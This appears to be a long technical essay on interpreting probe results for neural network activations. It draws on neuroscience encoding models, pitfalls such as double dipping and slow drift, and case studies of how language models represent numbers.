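*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions in training. It requires two controls: random labels and an input-only baseline, which is the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

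Garg develops the second kind of control into a scale for probe scores. Let T be the target, I the full input, and O a restricted description of the input that the researcher declares, such as the spelling of a place name. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could obtain from O, and the ceiling is the highest it could obtain from I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

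The difference between them is the headroom. A probe with a score of R² recovers the share

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 0 when the probe predicts the target no better than is possible from the simple inputs, and 1 when it predicts as well as is possible from the full input. For categorical targets, accuracy replaces R². The researcher estimates the floor by training several kinds of predictor on O, choosing the best on selection data and scoring it on test data. Underestimating either the floor or the ceiling makes U too high.

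The ceiling matters when the input doesn't fully determine the target. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the total weight the studies deserved. On noisier studies, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the networks still recovered about the same share of what the data revealed, and the drop in R² isn't evidence that they encoded the weight less well.

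For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. Garg trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT, using eight random positions from each of 1,000 games and splitting the data by game. Linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.745 for black/white/empty and 0.986 for mine/yours/empty. Garg compared these with three floors, each adding inputs to the previous one. None of the floors accounted for discs changing colour.

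| Inputs added to the floor | Floor, black/white | Headroom recovered: linear | Headroom recovered: nonlinear | Floor, mine/yours | Headroom recovered: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and the square's location | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Which moves were recent | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear black/white probe scores below the strictest floor, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks the board. The mine/yours probe closes 92% of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy, and most of its remaining errors could come from the small training set, which has about 4,700 positions per square.

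Both conclusions hold when the nonlinear floors are replaced with linear ones, which match the linear probe. Garg found linear floors of 0.762 for black/white and 0.803 for mine/yours. Adding the activations to the simple inputs also supports both conclusions. Accuracy went from 0.768 to 0.767 for black/white and from 0.808 to 0.989 for mine/yours.

The table also shows how much the results depend on the choice of O. With the weakest floor, the linear black/white probe seems to recover a third of the headroom. Choosing the floor after seeing the scores would be another forking path, so Garg recommends declaring O, I and T in advance and reporting several nested floors when no single choice is obvious.

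### Each target needs its own floor

Some candidate targets can be much easier to predict than others from the same inputs. Garg shows this with published probes that use Llama 2's activations to predict where places are, or when people lived and works appeared. The floor is the score from predicting the target using only the spelling of the name, title or headline. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate it.

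| Target | Floor, R² | Probe on Llama 2 7B, R² | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 70% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | −17% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 46% |
| Dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 75% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 21% |

The probe for songs, films and books has the same R² as the probe for historical figures but recovers far more of its headroom. The probe for places worldwide has the highest R² but ranks second by share of headroom recovered. A search that ranked these targets by R² would favour those that are easier to predict from spelling.

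In the Othello family, even a perfect probe could barely beat the strictest floor on three of the seven targets. The move number nearly always determines whose turn it is, and the floor's other inputs include whether the player to move placed the disc. Together, these two facts determine the colour that was placed. A perfect probe for any of these three targets would show only that the network had retained information that was in its input. The other four targets involve changes of colour, so the network would have to compute them. The three easy targets can still help to show which encoding the network uses, because that only requires comparing linear probes with one another.

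Ranking candidates by U instead of raw score creates a problem when the headroom is small. Garg examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. Predicting these attributes from the words of the conversation alone gave floors between 0.92 and 0.98. For education, the probe scored about one point below the floor, and U was −0.24. On 1,000 independent test items, an accuracy of 97% has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. With three points of headroom, that becomes a standard deviation of 0.18 in U, so a search for the highest U would tend to pick targets that have little headroom and whose probes scored well by chance. Setting a minimum headroom before the search prevents this. Computing a floor requires only inputs and labels, so a researcher can do it while listing the candidates and exclude targets with too little headroom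 before training any probes.

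## Comparing rival targets: what neuroscience learned from encoding models

Probe scores for two targets are hard to compare because each target has its own baseline and sometimes its own metric. Neuroscientists, who call probing "decoding", had the same problem with brain recordings, and many dealt with it by reversing the regression. An encoding model predicts neural activity from features of the stimulus, so rival definitions of the target can be compared by how well they predict the same measurements.

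Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, describe an encoding model as two steps. A fixed function, usually nonlinear, turns each stimulus s into a list of features f(s), called a feature space. A linear regression then predicts the activity of one voxel or neuron:

activity = b·f(s) + constant + noise.

The regression learns only the weights b. The choice of f is the hypothesis about what the brain represents, just as the choice of target is the hypothesis in probing.

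In the work they review, people looked at photographs of natural scenes in a scanner. One feature space described each photograph by its Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches at many positions, orientations and scales. Another gave only the scene's category. The two predicted activity equally well but in different voxels, with the wavelets doing best in early visual areas and the categories in later ones. With decoders, the researchers would have had to compare the percentage of categories guessed correctly with a correlation for the wavelets.

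Naselaris and colleagues give a second reason to prefer encoding models. Any number of decoders could each predict a different feature space perfectly from the same activity. An encoding model instead predicts the activity, and once its features explain all the variance except noise, other features can't add to the explanation.

In the Othello example, suppose the four combinations of disc (mine or yours) and turn (black or white) are equally common for a board square, and their average activations lie at the corners of a square, with mine/yours along one axis and turn along the other. A linear probe can perfectly classify the target "black disc with black to move" because it picks out one corner. As a feature in an encoding model, though, this target explains only a third of the variance in these averages, because it treats the other three corners as the same. Mine/yours and turn each explain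 half, and black/white explains none.

Linear encoding models can't distinguish between sets of features that span the same space. For example, m + t and m − t would together predict the activations exactly as well as m and t do, because each feature in one pair is a linear combination of the features in the other. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn against the "feature fallacy" of concluding from a model's success that the brain encodes the model's particular features. The success is evidence for the whole space that the features span.

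### Predicting new stimuli and finding the noise ceiling

A researcher fits the weights on some stimuli and scores the predictions on others. The meaning of the score depends on how much the test data differ from the data used for fitting. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish new measurements of the same stimuli, new stimuli of the same kind, and stimuli of a different kind. A decoder that separates one photograph of a cat from one of a dog would work on recordings from the retina, because any two images produce different activity there. To show that an area separates the categories, the researcher has to test the decoder on photographs of other cats and dogs.

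Even a perfect model can't predict noise. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, explain how to find the upper limit, called the noise ceiling, by presenting the same stimuli several times. Whatever part of the response repeats is signal, and the rest is noise. The highest possible R² is

ceiling = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

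If the noise is independent between presentations of the same stimulus, the correlation between responses to two presentations equals the fraction of variance that a model could explain, called the noise ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.40, a model with an R² of 0.30 explains 75% of the explainable variance. Averaging four presentations cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the ceiling to 0.73, so researchers need to divide each R² by its ceiling before comparing experiments with different numbers of repetitions.

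### Dividing the credit between correlated rivals

Suppose that feature space A predicts a voxel with an R² of 0.30, B with 0.28, and a joint model containing both with 0.33. Variance partitioning divides the joint score into three parts:

- unique to A: 0.33 − 0.28 = 0.05
- unique to B: 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03
- shared: 0.30 + 0.28 − 0.33 = 0.25

We would conclude from a winner-take-all comparison that the voxel encodes A. The partition shows that three quarters of the explained variance could be attributed to either A or B. No further analysis of these data can assign this shared part to one of them, because A and B rise and fall together in the stimuli. Assigning it would require new stimuli in which A and B vary independently.

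The shared part can be negative. Suppose A is the signal plus a disturbance of equal variance, and B is the disturbance alone. A has an R² of 0.5, B has 0, and together they have 1. The shared part is then −0.5, because B helps only by removing the disturbance from A. Ranking candidates by their separate scores would discard B.

The number of parts grows quickly. For m feature spaces there are 2ᵐ − 1, which is 127 for seven spaces and over four million for 22. Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore propose a measure with one share per feature space. Write the joint prediction ŷ as a sum of contributions ŷⱼ, one from each space, and let the activity y have mean zero. The share of space j is

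Σ ŷⱼ(2y − ŷ) / Σ y².

The shares add up to the joint R², but they no longer show which spaces overlap.

### Banded ridge regression

A joint model with thousands of features overfits unless its weights are constrained. Ridge regression constrains them by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, with λ chosen by cross-validation. A single λ applies the same penalty to every feature space, but different spaces rarely need the same one. A large space full of useless features needs a strong penalty, which shrinks the weights of a small space that needs none. With 1,000 samples, for example, a λ of 1,000 halves the weight of a single standardised feature that is uncorrelated with the rest. A feature that could have explained 30% of the variance then explains only 22.5%.

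A feature's units also affect how heavily it is penalized. Measuring a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes its weight a thousand times smaller and the penalty on that weight a million times smaller. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* (2025) gives differences in correlation, sparsity and predictive power as further reasons why feature spaces need different penalty strengths, and notes that most earlier work combining feature spaces used the same strength for all of them.

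Banded ridge regression, which Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues brought to brain imaging in 2019, gives each feature space its own penalty. It minimises

‖y − Σᵢ Xᵢbᵢ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖bᵢ‖²,

where Xᵢ holds the features of space i for every stimulus and bᵢ holds their weights. If a space doesn't help to predict held-out data, cross-validation gives it a very large λᵢ, which in effect removes it from the model.

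Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues used the method on brain recordings from people watching films. A model with only semantic features, such as which objects and actions were on screen, predicted activity even in low-level visual areas. It could do this without those areas representing meaning, because objects and actions in films tend to occur with particular patterns of motion. When the researchers fitted semantic and motion features jointly with separate penalties, the semantic features no longer contributed to predictions in low-level areas, and the motion features did not contribute in semantic areas.

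Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 22 feature spaces to predict activity in 85,483 voxels from one person watching short films. For most of the well-predicted voxels, ordinary ridge regression spread its prediction over the equivalent of 2.4 to 10.3 spaces, and banded ridge regression over 1.0 to 3.7. The banded model also predicted new data better. But it cannot choose between two identical spaces, and how it splits the credit between them can depend on details such as where the optimisation starts. A sparse result is therefore weak evidence against a feature space nearly identical to the one the model favours.

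### How flexible the mapping should be

Researchers disagree about how flexible the regression should be. Naselaris and colleagues defend linear mappings by pointing out that a powerful nonlinear classifier could probably tell faces from houses using activity in the retina, yet nobody thinks the retina represents those categories. Dupré la Tour and colleagues make the same argument for encoding models. Pixels determine what a picture shows, so a nonlinear regression on pixels might predict activity in an area that represents meaning.

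Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider a linear mapping useful but neither neutral nor necessarily strict. Single neurons can perform some simple nonlinear readouts, so a linear decoder may miss information that the brain uses. An encoding model with arbitrary linear weights can mix its features freely for each voxel. Representational similarity analysis, in its basic form, is the opposite extreme because it fits no weights. It measures how different the activity is for each pair of stimuli and checks whether the hypothesised features differ in the same pattern. A researcher can also choose a middle option that allows one weight per feature and no mixing.

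Stricter mappings rule out more rivals, but not all of them. Similarity analysis also can't show whether a network stores m and t or their sum and difference, because m + t and m − t are just m and t rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged.

### Direction or muscles in the motor cortex

In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in different directions. Many cells fired most when the hand moved in one preferred direction. Earlier studies of single-joint movements had found activity related to muscle force. Each group found correlates of the variables its experiments were designed around.

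James Ashe and Georgopoulos later regressed the activity of each of 290 cells separately on the direction, velocity, position and acceleration of the movement. They labelled each cell by the variable with the highest R², which was most often direction.

In 2000 Emanuel Todorov argued that the cells might simply be activating muscles. The force of a muscle depends on its length and on how fast it is shortening, as well as on its activation. To produce a given force, the cortex has to compensate for both, so its output should follow

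force on external objects + m·acceleration + b·velocity + k·position,

where m, b and k are the inertia, damping and stiffness of the arm, and a further factor corrects the external force for the arm's geometry. Todorov simulated cells that followed a version of this equation, with no separate signal for direction, and classified them by the same procedure.

| Label | Recorded cells | Simulated cells | Correct label for simulated cells |
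|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 47% | 43% | 0% |
| Velocity | 40% | 39% | 49% |
| Position | 7% | 16% | 46% |
| Acceleration | 7% | 2% | 5% |

The procedure found direction cells in simulated data that contained none. The simulated cells mixed several variables, and the procedure tended to label a cell "direction" when no single variable fitted it well.

Georgopoulos and Ashe replied that a square-root transformation of the firing rates, which Todorov had copied from their analysis, had not biased the results, because removing it changed the percentages for the recorded cells by only 1.9 points on average. Todorov answered that this showed only that any bias was the same with and without the transformation. Measuring the bias requires simulated cells, because nobody knows the correct labels for real ones. Without the transformation, the procedure still labelled 26% of the simulated cells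 as direction cells.

Daniel Moran and Andrew Schwartz criticized the muscle model, which treats even inactive muscles as springs. Todorov repeated one of the main predictions with a much more detailed muscle model and got similar results. Stephen Scott, commenting on the exchange, thought the simulation had shown that another explanation was possible but hadn't disproved that the cortex encodes the hand's direction. That seems right, since the correlations fit both accounts and the best-fitting label was therefore weak evidence for either.

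Todorov also pointed out that the labels depend on the task. A cell that looks velocity-related could look position-related if the monkey moved slowly enough, because the velocity term would shrink. A search over probe targets can fail in both ways. Before trusting the winning target, a researcher can simulate activations from each candidate and from mixtures of candidates, then count how often the full search selects the right one.

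### Double dipping

The second problem is using the same data both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping". They examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 (42%) contained such an analysis, and another 20 didn't give enough detail to tell.

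To show how much damage selecting voxels with the test data can do, researchers took recordings of people judging pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, which looks like a clean split. The classifier identified both the task and the category of object with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy fell to chance for the task but only to about 75% for the category.

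A strict selection threshold doesn't solve the problem. A second demonstration simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. It located the region by comparing A with D, properly corrected for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection had favoured voxels at the region's edge where noise happened to raise the response to A.

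Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular part and the distortion might be small. Neuroscientists have since argued about which practices are affected and how badly, but have rarely disputed the mechanism.

The dead-salmon study warned about testing many voxels without correction. Here the tests were corrected, but the selection still leaked information from the test data. The same leak would occur in probing if a researcher used all the data to choose the 50 activation coordinates that differed most between "mine" and "yours", then split the data to compare mine/yours with black/white. The comparison would favour mine/yours even though the probes were not trained on the test games.

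### Action values and slow drift

An animal that chooses repeatedly between two levers can learn how much reward to expect from each. These expectations are called action values. A common model updates the value Q of the chosen action after each trial by

Q ← Q + α(reward − Q),

where α is the learning rate. Many studies had regressed the activity of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, on the two estimated values. They labelled a neuron an action-value neuron if its activity was significantly related to exactly one of them. Depending on the threshold, between 12% and 40% of neurons qualified.

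Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this analysis to neurons unrelated to the values. They used simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and real neurons paired with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. About 10% should have passed by chance.

| Neurons | Labelled as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that do encode an action value | 42% |
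| Simulated neurons that drift at random | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex, unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Anaesthetised rats' auditory cortex, unrelated experiment | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia, paired with unrelated values | 43% |

The test assumed that trials were independent. Action values change slowly because the animal learns slowly, and firing rates change slowly for many reasons. Two slowly changing quantities often rise or fall together for a while, and the test counted each trial in that stretch as separate evidence. Doubling the number of blocks didn't help. For randomly drifting neurons, longer experiments can produce more false positives, because the threshold for significance becomes easier to pass.

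Their remedy was to compare each neuron's fit to the values from its own session with its fit to the values from other sessions. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, this reduced the share of neurons classified as encoding action values from 32% to 3.6%, and about 2% would pass by chance. The test is less sensitive than the standard one and detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that encoded a value.

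They also identified a problem unrelated to drift. A neuron might encode the policy, meaning the probability of choosing an action, which an animal can learn without computing any values. The policy tends to rise with one action value and fall with the other. In a noisy recording, often only one of these two correlations is significant, and the rule then counts the neuron as encoding that action value. It mislabelled 38% of simulated policy neurons in this way because it treats a correlation that isn't significant as if it were zero. It is the same mistake to conclude that a network encodes mine/yours "and not" black/white because only one probe passed a threshold. Testing the difference directly avoids this mistake.

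Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalyzing recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They checked four stricter tests on simulated neurons that drifted about as much as their real ones, and all four kept false positives near 5%. In the rat recordings, action-value signals survived in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum, even when tested against values from other sessions. Shin and colleagues consider that test too strict for their experiment because values from different sessions resembled each other. The side with the higher chance of reward always switched from one block to the next, and the blocks were of similar length.

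The answer on policy is less decisive. Most action-value neurons also responded to the sum of the two values, their difference, or both, and no more than 23% in any area of the rat brain responded to an action value alone. A regression on the sum and difference fits exactly as well as one on the two values, which is another instance of the feature fallacy. Drift can't explain all the signals, but the regressions don't show that the brain stores them as action values.

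Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) stimulated dopamine neurons in mice while recording 5,109 units in the striatum. It concludes that the stimulation was enough to create action-value signals in some of those units.

### Predicting a network's activations

 *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which brings methods from neuroscience to artificial networks, discusses encoding models alongside probes. An encoding comparison of rival targets could work as follows:

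1. Split the data by independent unit, such as the game, into training, selection and test sets.
2. Turn each candidate into a feature space that covers the whole input. For mine/yours, this means 64 columns, coded +1 for mine, −1 for yours and 0 for empty. Give all the candidates the same extra columns for things that none of them is about, such as which squares are empty and the move number.
3. Fit a regression from each feature space to the activations at one layer, choosing the penalties without the test set.
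4. Predict the activations x for the test games and compute R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², which adds up the errors over all the numbers in the activation.
5. Fit the joint models and partition the variance.
6. Repeat the analysis with whole games shuffled, to see what slow changes over a game can produce by themselves.

Partitioning the variance among the seven Othello targets made by multiplying p, f and t would be simple if the eight joint states were equally common. The targets would then be uncorrelated, and their separate R² values for a square would add up to the total share of variance that depends on the square's joint state. A large share for mine/yours and almost nothing for black/white would support the relative encoding, while seven similar shares would not. In real games the states aren't equally common, so the joint models are still necessary.

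A network given the same input twice produces practically the same activation, so the noise ceiling is 1, and the network's own layers are an encoding model that reaches it without explaining anything. A more useful ceiling is the share of variance that depends on the board and not on the moves that led to it. To estimate this share, different games that arrive at the same position, with the same player to move, can be treated as repeated presentations. If one activation coordinate has a correlation of 0.6 between such games, no definition of the board's state can explain more than 60% of its variance. This assumes that positions reachable by several sequences of moves are typical of the rest.

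Nearly unlimited data makes the penalties less important and almost any difference statistically significant. It doesn't remove drift or distinguish rival targets that always occur together. The researcher's main advantage over a neuroscientist is being able to generate inputs in which those targets occur separately.

Encoding scores also depend on the scale of the activations. In the example with coordinates m and t, multiplying the first coordinate by ten would raise the share of variance that mine/yours explains from 50% to 99%, but it wouldn't change the accuracy of an unpenalised linear probe. A high encoding score therefore doesn't show that the network relies on a variable. Reporting both scores makes sense because the probe measures how easily a target can be read, and the encoding model measures how much of the activity the target accounts for.

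Neuroscientists rely on these comparisons partly because they can rarely change the activity of chosen neurons precisely. Geiger and colleagues point out that in artificial networks, only the computation the tools require limits what researchers can observe and change. When two candidates share most of their explained variance, a researcher can therefore test them by altering the activations and seeing which one predicts the change in output. The comparison between direction and muscle activation in the motor cortex was left unresolved without such a test.

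## Two searches examined: numbers in language models and planetary orbits

A probe can be trained to predict a number such as 375 as its value, the logarithm of its value, or the digits 3, 7 and 5. Three groups have looked for numbers in the activations of language models, each using a different target, and all three reported success. As with direction and muscle force in the motor cortex, these separate successes don't show which target best describes the activity.

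### Three targets for a number

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, using equally many examples of each length. They trained linear probes to predict log₂ x, choosing the logarithm for numerical stability because the values cover a wide range. R² was high at every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better.

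A high R² means little with this target. If numbers are spread evenly within each digit length, a predictor that always guesses the average logarithm for a number's length already has an R² of about 0.99. The first-layer probes did something similar, since their predictions for numbers of equal length formed horizontal lines. Zhu and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the predictions at every layer came within 1% of the true number. If errors were normally distributed, having half of the predictions within 1% would correspond to an R² above 0.99999. A probe can therefore have an R² that rounds to 1.00 and still be too imprecise for calculating 375 + 43.

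Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that language models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer was 833, it was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. A noisy representation of the overall value would produce near misses, so they suspected that the network stores each digit separately. Their target for a digit t in base b is a pair of numbers,

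( cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b) ),

which places the digit on a circle with b evenly spaced marks. The probe predicts the pair by linear regression, and the angle of the predicted point gives the digit.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reversed the regression by fitting an encoding model, which predicts the activation for a number a from a itself and from cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, these features trace a helix as a increases, because the cosine and sine go round a circle while a moves along a line. With four periods, there are four circles and one shared line.

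### Why a digit needs a circle

Even with digits as the target, there are several ways to code them. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) compared several codings on the same activations. They gave 800 three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B and probed for the first digit of the answer it was about to produce. A linear regression that predicted the digit as a plain number, with predictions rounded to the nearest integer, had low accuracy at every layer. A circular probe, a linear classifier with ten categories, and a small nonlinear network each reached about 92% in the last few layers.

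The plain number can fail badly as a target. Suppose that the activations hold only the ten digits, at even intervals on a circle. The best linear prediction of the digit then has an R² of 0.63. It predicts 3.5 for the digit 0, 1.9 for 1, 1.3 for 2 and 1.9 for 3. After rounding, eight of the ten digits come out wrong, and the predictions for 4 and 5 are exactly halfway between two integers. The classifier can still identify every digit, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. If the ten average activations had been in general position with little noise, the plain number would have worked too, so its failure is some evidence for a circle.

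*Language models learn universal representations of numbers* finds equivalent wave-like structures in the number embeddings of different model families, so the pattern isn't specific to Gemma. The paper argues that a probe has to account for this structure to measure how accurately a model encodes numbers.

### Fifteen bases compared

Levy and Geva fed the numbers up to 2,000 into Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, one at a time, and took the activation at the last token. For each base, they trained probes on 1,800 numbers and validated them on the other 200. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the probes' accuracies, averaged over layers from the third onwards. The last column is a rough conversion of the Llama score, assuming that all digits are equally hard and errors are independent.

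| Base | Digits needed | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Equivalent accuracy per digit, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 85% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 92% |
| 6 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 55% |
| 7, 8, 9 | 4 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.05–0.08 | 49–53% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 98% |
| 11, 12 | 4 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.04–0.12 | 49–53% |
| 13, 14 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05–0.06 | 39% |
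| 1,000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | – |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

The all-digit score puts small bases at a disadvantage because they need more digits. A probe that gets each digit right 95% of the time recovers a four-digit number 81% of the time, but an eleven-digit number only 57% of the time, so base 2, which needs eleven digits, looks worse than it is. But this can't explain why base 10 scores highest. Bases 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 also need four digits and score below 0.13, and bases 13 and 14 need only three and do no better.

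The two largest bases are at a different disadvantage because the probe must read the angle much more precisely. In base 2,000 the whole number is a single digit, and neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart on the circle, compared with 36 degrees in base 10. A score of zero shows that the probe can't read an angle that precisely, but the activations may still contain the approximate value, which Zhu and colleagues' probes could read.

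Luck is also unlikely to explain the result, even without a separate test set. With 200 numbers, a true accuracy of 0.91 has a standard error of two percentage points, and most of the alternatives are more than 75 points behind. Base 5 is the exception. Levy and Geva also report accuracy at the best layer for each base, and for Mistral this is 1.00 for base 10 and 0.98 for base 5, a difference of about four numbers out of 200. If the base 10 probe is right and the base 5 probe wrong on all four, the two-sided p-value is 0.125, before any correction for choosing the layer on the same 200 numbers. Base 10's lead is much clearer in the averages over layers.

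Llama 3 provides stronger evidence than Mistral. Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time, so a probe might recover the digits because the activations retain the input, and the input-only floor is high. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, and the token for 512 doesn't indicate that the number begins with a 5. A probe can therefore succeed on held-out numbers only if Llama 3 learned to represent numbers that share a digit in partly similar ways.

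### Number words and altered digits

Levy and Geva then applied the Llama probes to the words "zero" to "fifty", which were not used in training. Accuracy peaked at 68.6% (35 of the 51 words) in layer 14. Choosing the best layer inflates this somewhat, but guessing would be right only 2% of the time. Sun and colleagues similarly found that probes trained on bare sums could be used to detect errors in the steps of worked solutions to school word problems, with over 80% accuracy.

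Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the digits by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversing the activation along the two directions of one digit's probe. The probe places the ten digits evenly around a circle, so this should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around after 9. Changing the 7 in 375 this way should give 325.

| Digit altered | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
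| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An answer counted as close if, for example, the digit changed but was off by one. A random number would be exactly right 0.1% of the time, and a version of Zhu and colleagues' linear intervention, aimed at a specific number, was right less than 1% of the time. A random number below 1,000 would land within 100 of the intended one about 19% of the time, so the 47% "close" result for the hundreds digit is less impressive than the 50% for the other two digits. Levy and Geva also multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the network still answered with a number. The digits evidently affect the output, but most interventions did not produce the intended number, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that the network may hold other representations of the same number.

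Zhu and colleagues' interventions also partly support digits as the target. Pushing Mistral's activations along the probe's direction increased the answer in up to 73% of cases, but any increase counted as a success. In another experiment, they asked for 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at the digit 6 with the one from a run on 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number had become 5978. A probe at that position can read the value of all the digits so far, but the swap had the effect of changing only that digit.

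### The helix and the choice of period 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark found their periods by running the numbers 0 to 360 through GPT-J, an early open language model, and taking a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each period. The transform had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They stopped at 360 because it has many divisors, and they report that the peak at period 2 disappears with 361 inputs. They kept period 2 because later fits supported it.

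Period 100 has weaker support. It was strong in the transform, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say they are cautious about slow waves and chose it partly because people count in tens. Their main experiments use the numbers 0 to 99, which cover exactly one cycle of a wave with period 100. A straight line and the best-fitting wave of that period have a correlation of 0.78 over this range, so it is hard to distinguish a "hundreds circle" from a gentle bend in the line. Testing the period properly would require numbers covering several cycles, but GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, since the main direction of variation jumps at 100.

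To test the fit by intervention, they ran the network on a′ + b, replaced the activation for a′ with the helix's reconstruction of the activation for a, and measured how much the network's score for the answer a + b rose. The table compares the helix with four alternatives on three of their six tasks, using the best layer for each.

| Replacement activation | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
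| The real activation for a | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

On addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real activation and beat the principal components. This held when the helix was fitted on 80% of the numbers and tested on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. A flexible target needs this kind of control task. But the principal components did better on multiplication by 1.5, integer division by 5 and a simple equation, so the helix describes what GPT-J uses for addition better than it describes everything GPT-J represents about a number.

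The same network also shows why a good linear fit to the value isn't enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the activations with an R² of 0.997, which leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for numbers up to 99. Adding numbers along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

### Peaks that a linear probe can't use

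A peak in a Fourier transform can suggest a target for a linear probe, but it can't show that the probe will be able to predict it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained language model they examined and in older word vectors. The peaks even appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no neural network.

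They then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the remainder of n after division by T from the network's embedding of n. They scored the classifier by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. In networks trained on the same ten billion tokens, κ for T = 10 was 85% in a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, and 78% in a recent recurrent design. It was at chance in an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM had the largest peak at period 10.

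The mathematics is simple. The total strength of the peaks at period T and its fractions, divided by the number of inputs, equals the variance between the average embeddings of the T remainder classes. A peak therefore shows that the averages differ. A probe also needs the numbers within each class to lie close together in the directions that separate the averages. Suppose that the embedding is a single number,

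e(n) = A·(n mod 10) + B·⌊n/10⌋,

where ⌊n/10⌋ is n without its last digit. The strength of the peaks depends only on A. If B is tiny, the ten classes form ten clusters and a linear classifier can separate them. If B is large, numbers ending in 3 are scattered among all the others, and over the numbers 0 to 999 no linear classifier can be right more than 10.9% of the time.

The difference between the two cases came partly from the training data. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random draw that preserved only the overall frequencies, the transformer's peaks remained, but κ fell to chance. This result is a reason for caution in selecting targets by their spectrum. It weakens the case for the helix less, because Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the helix by intervention.

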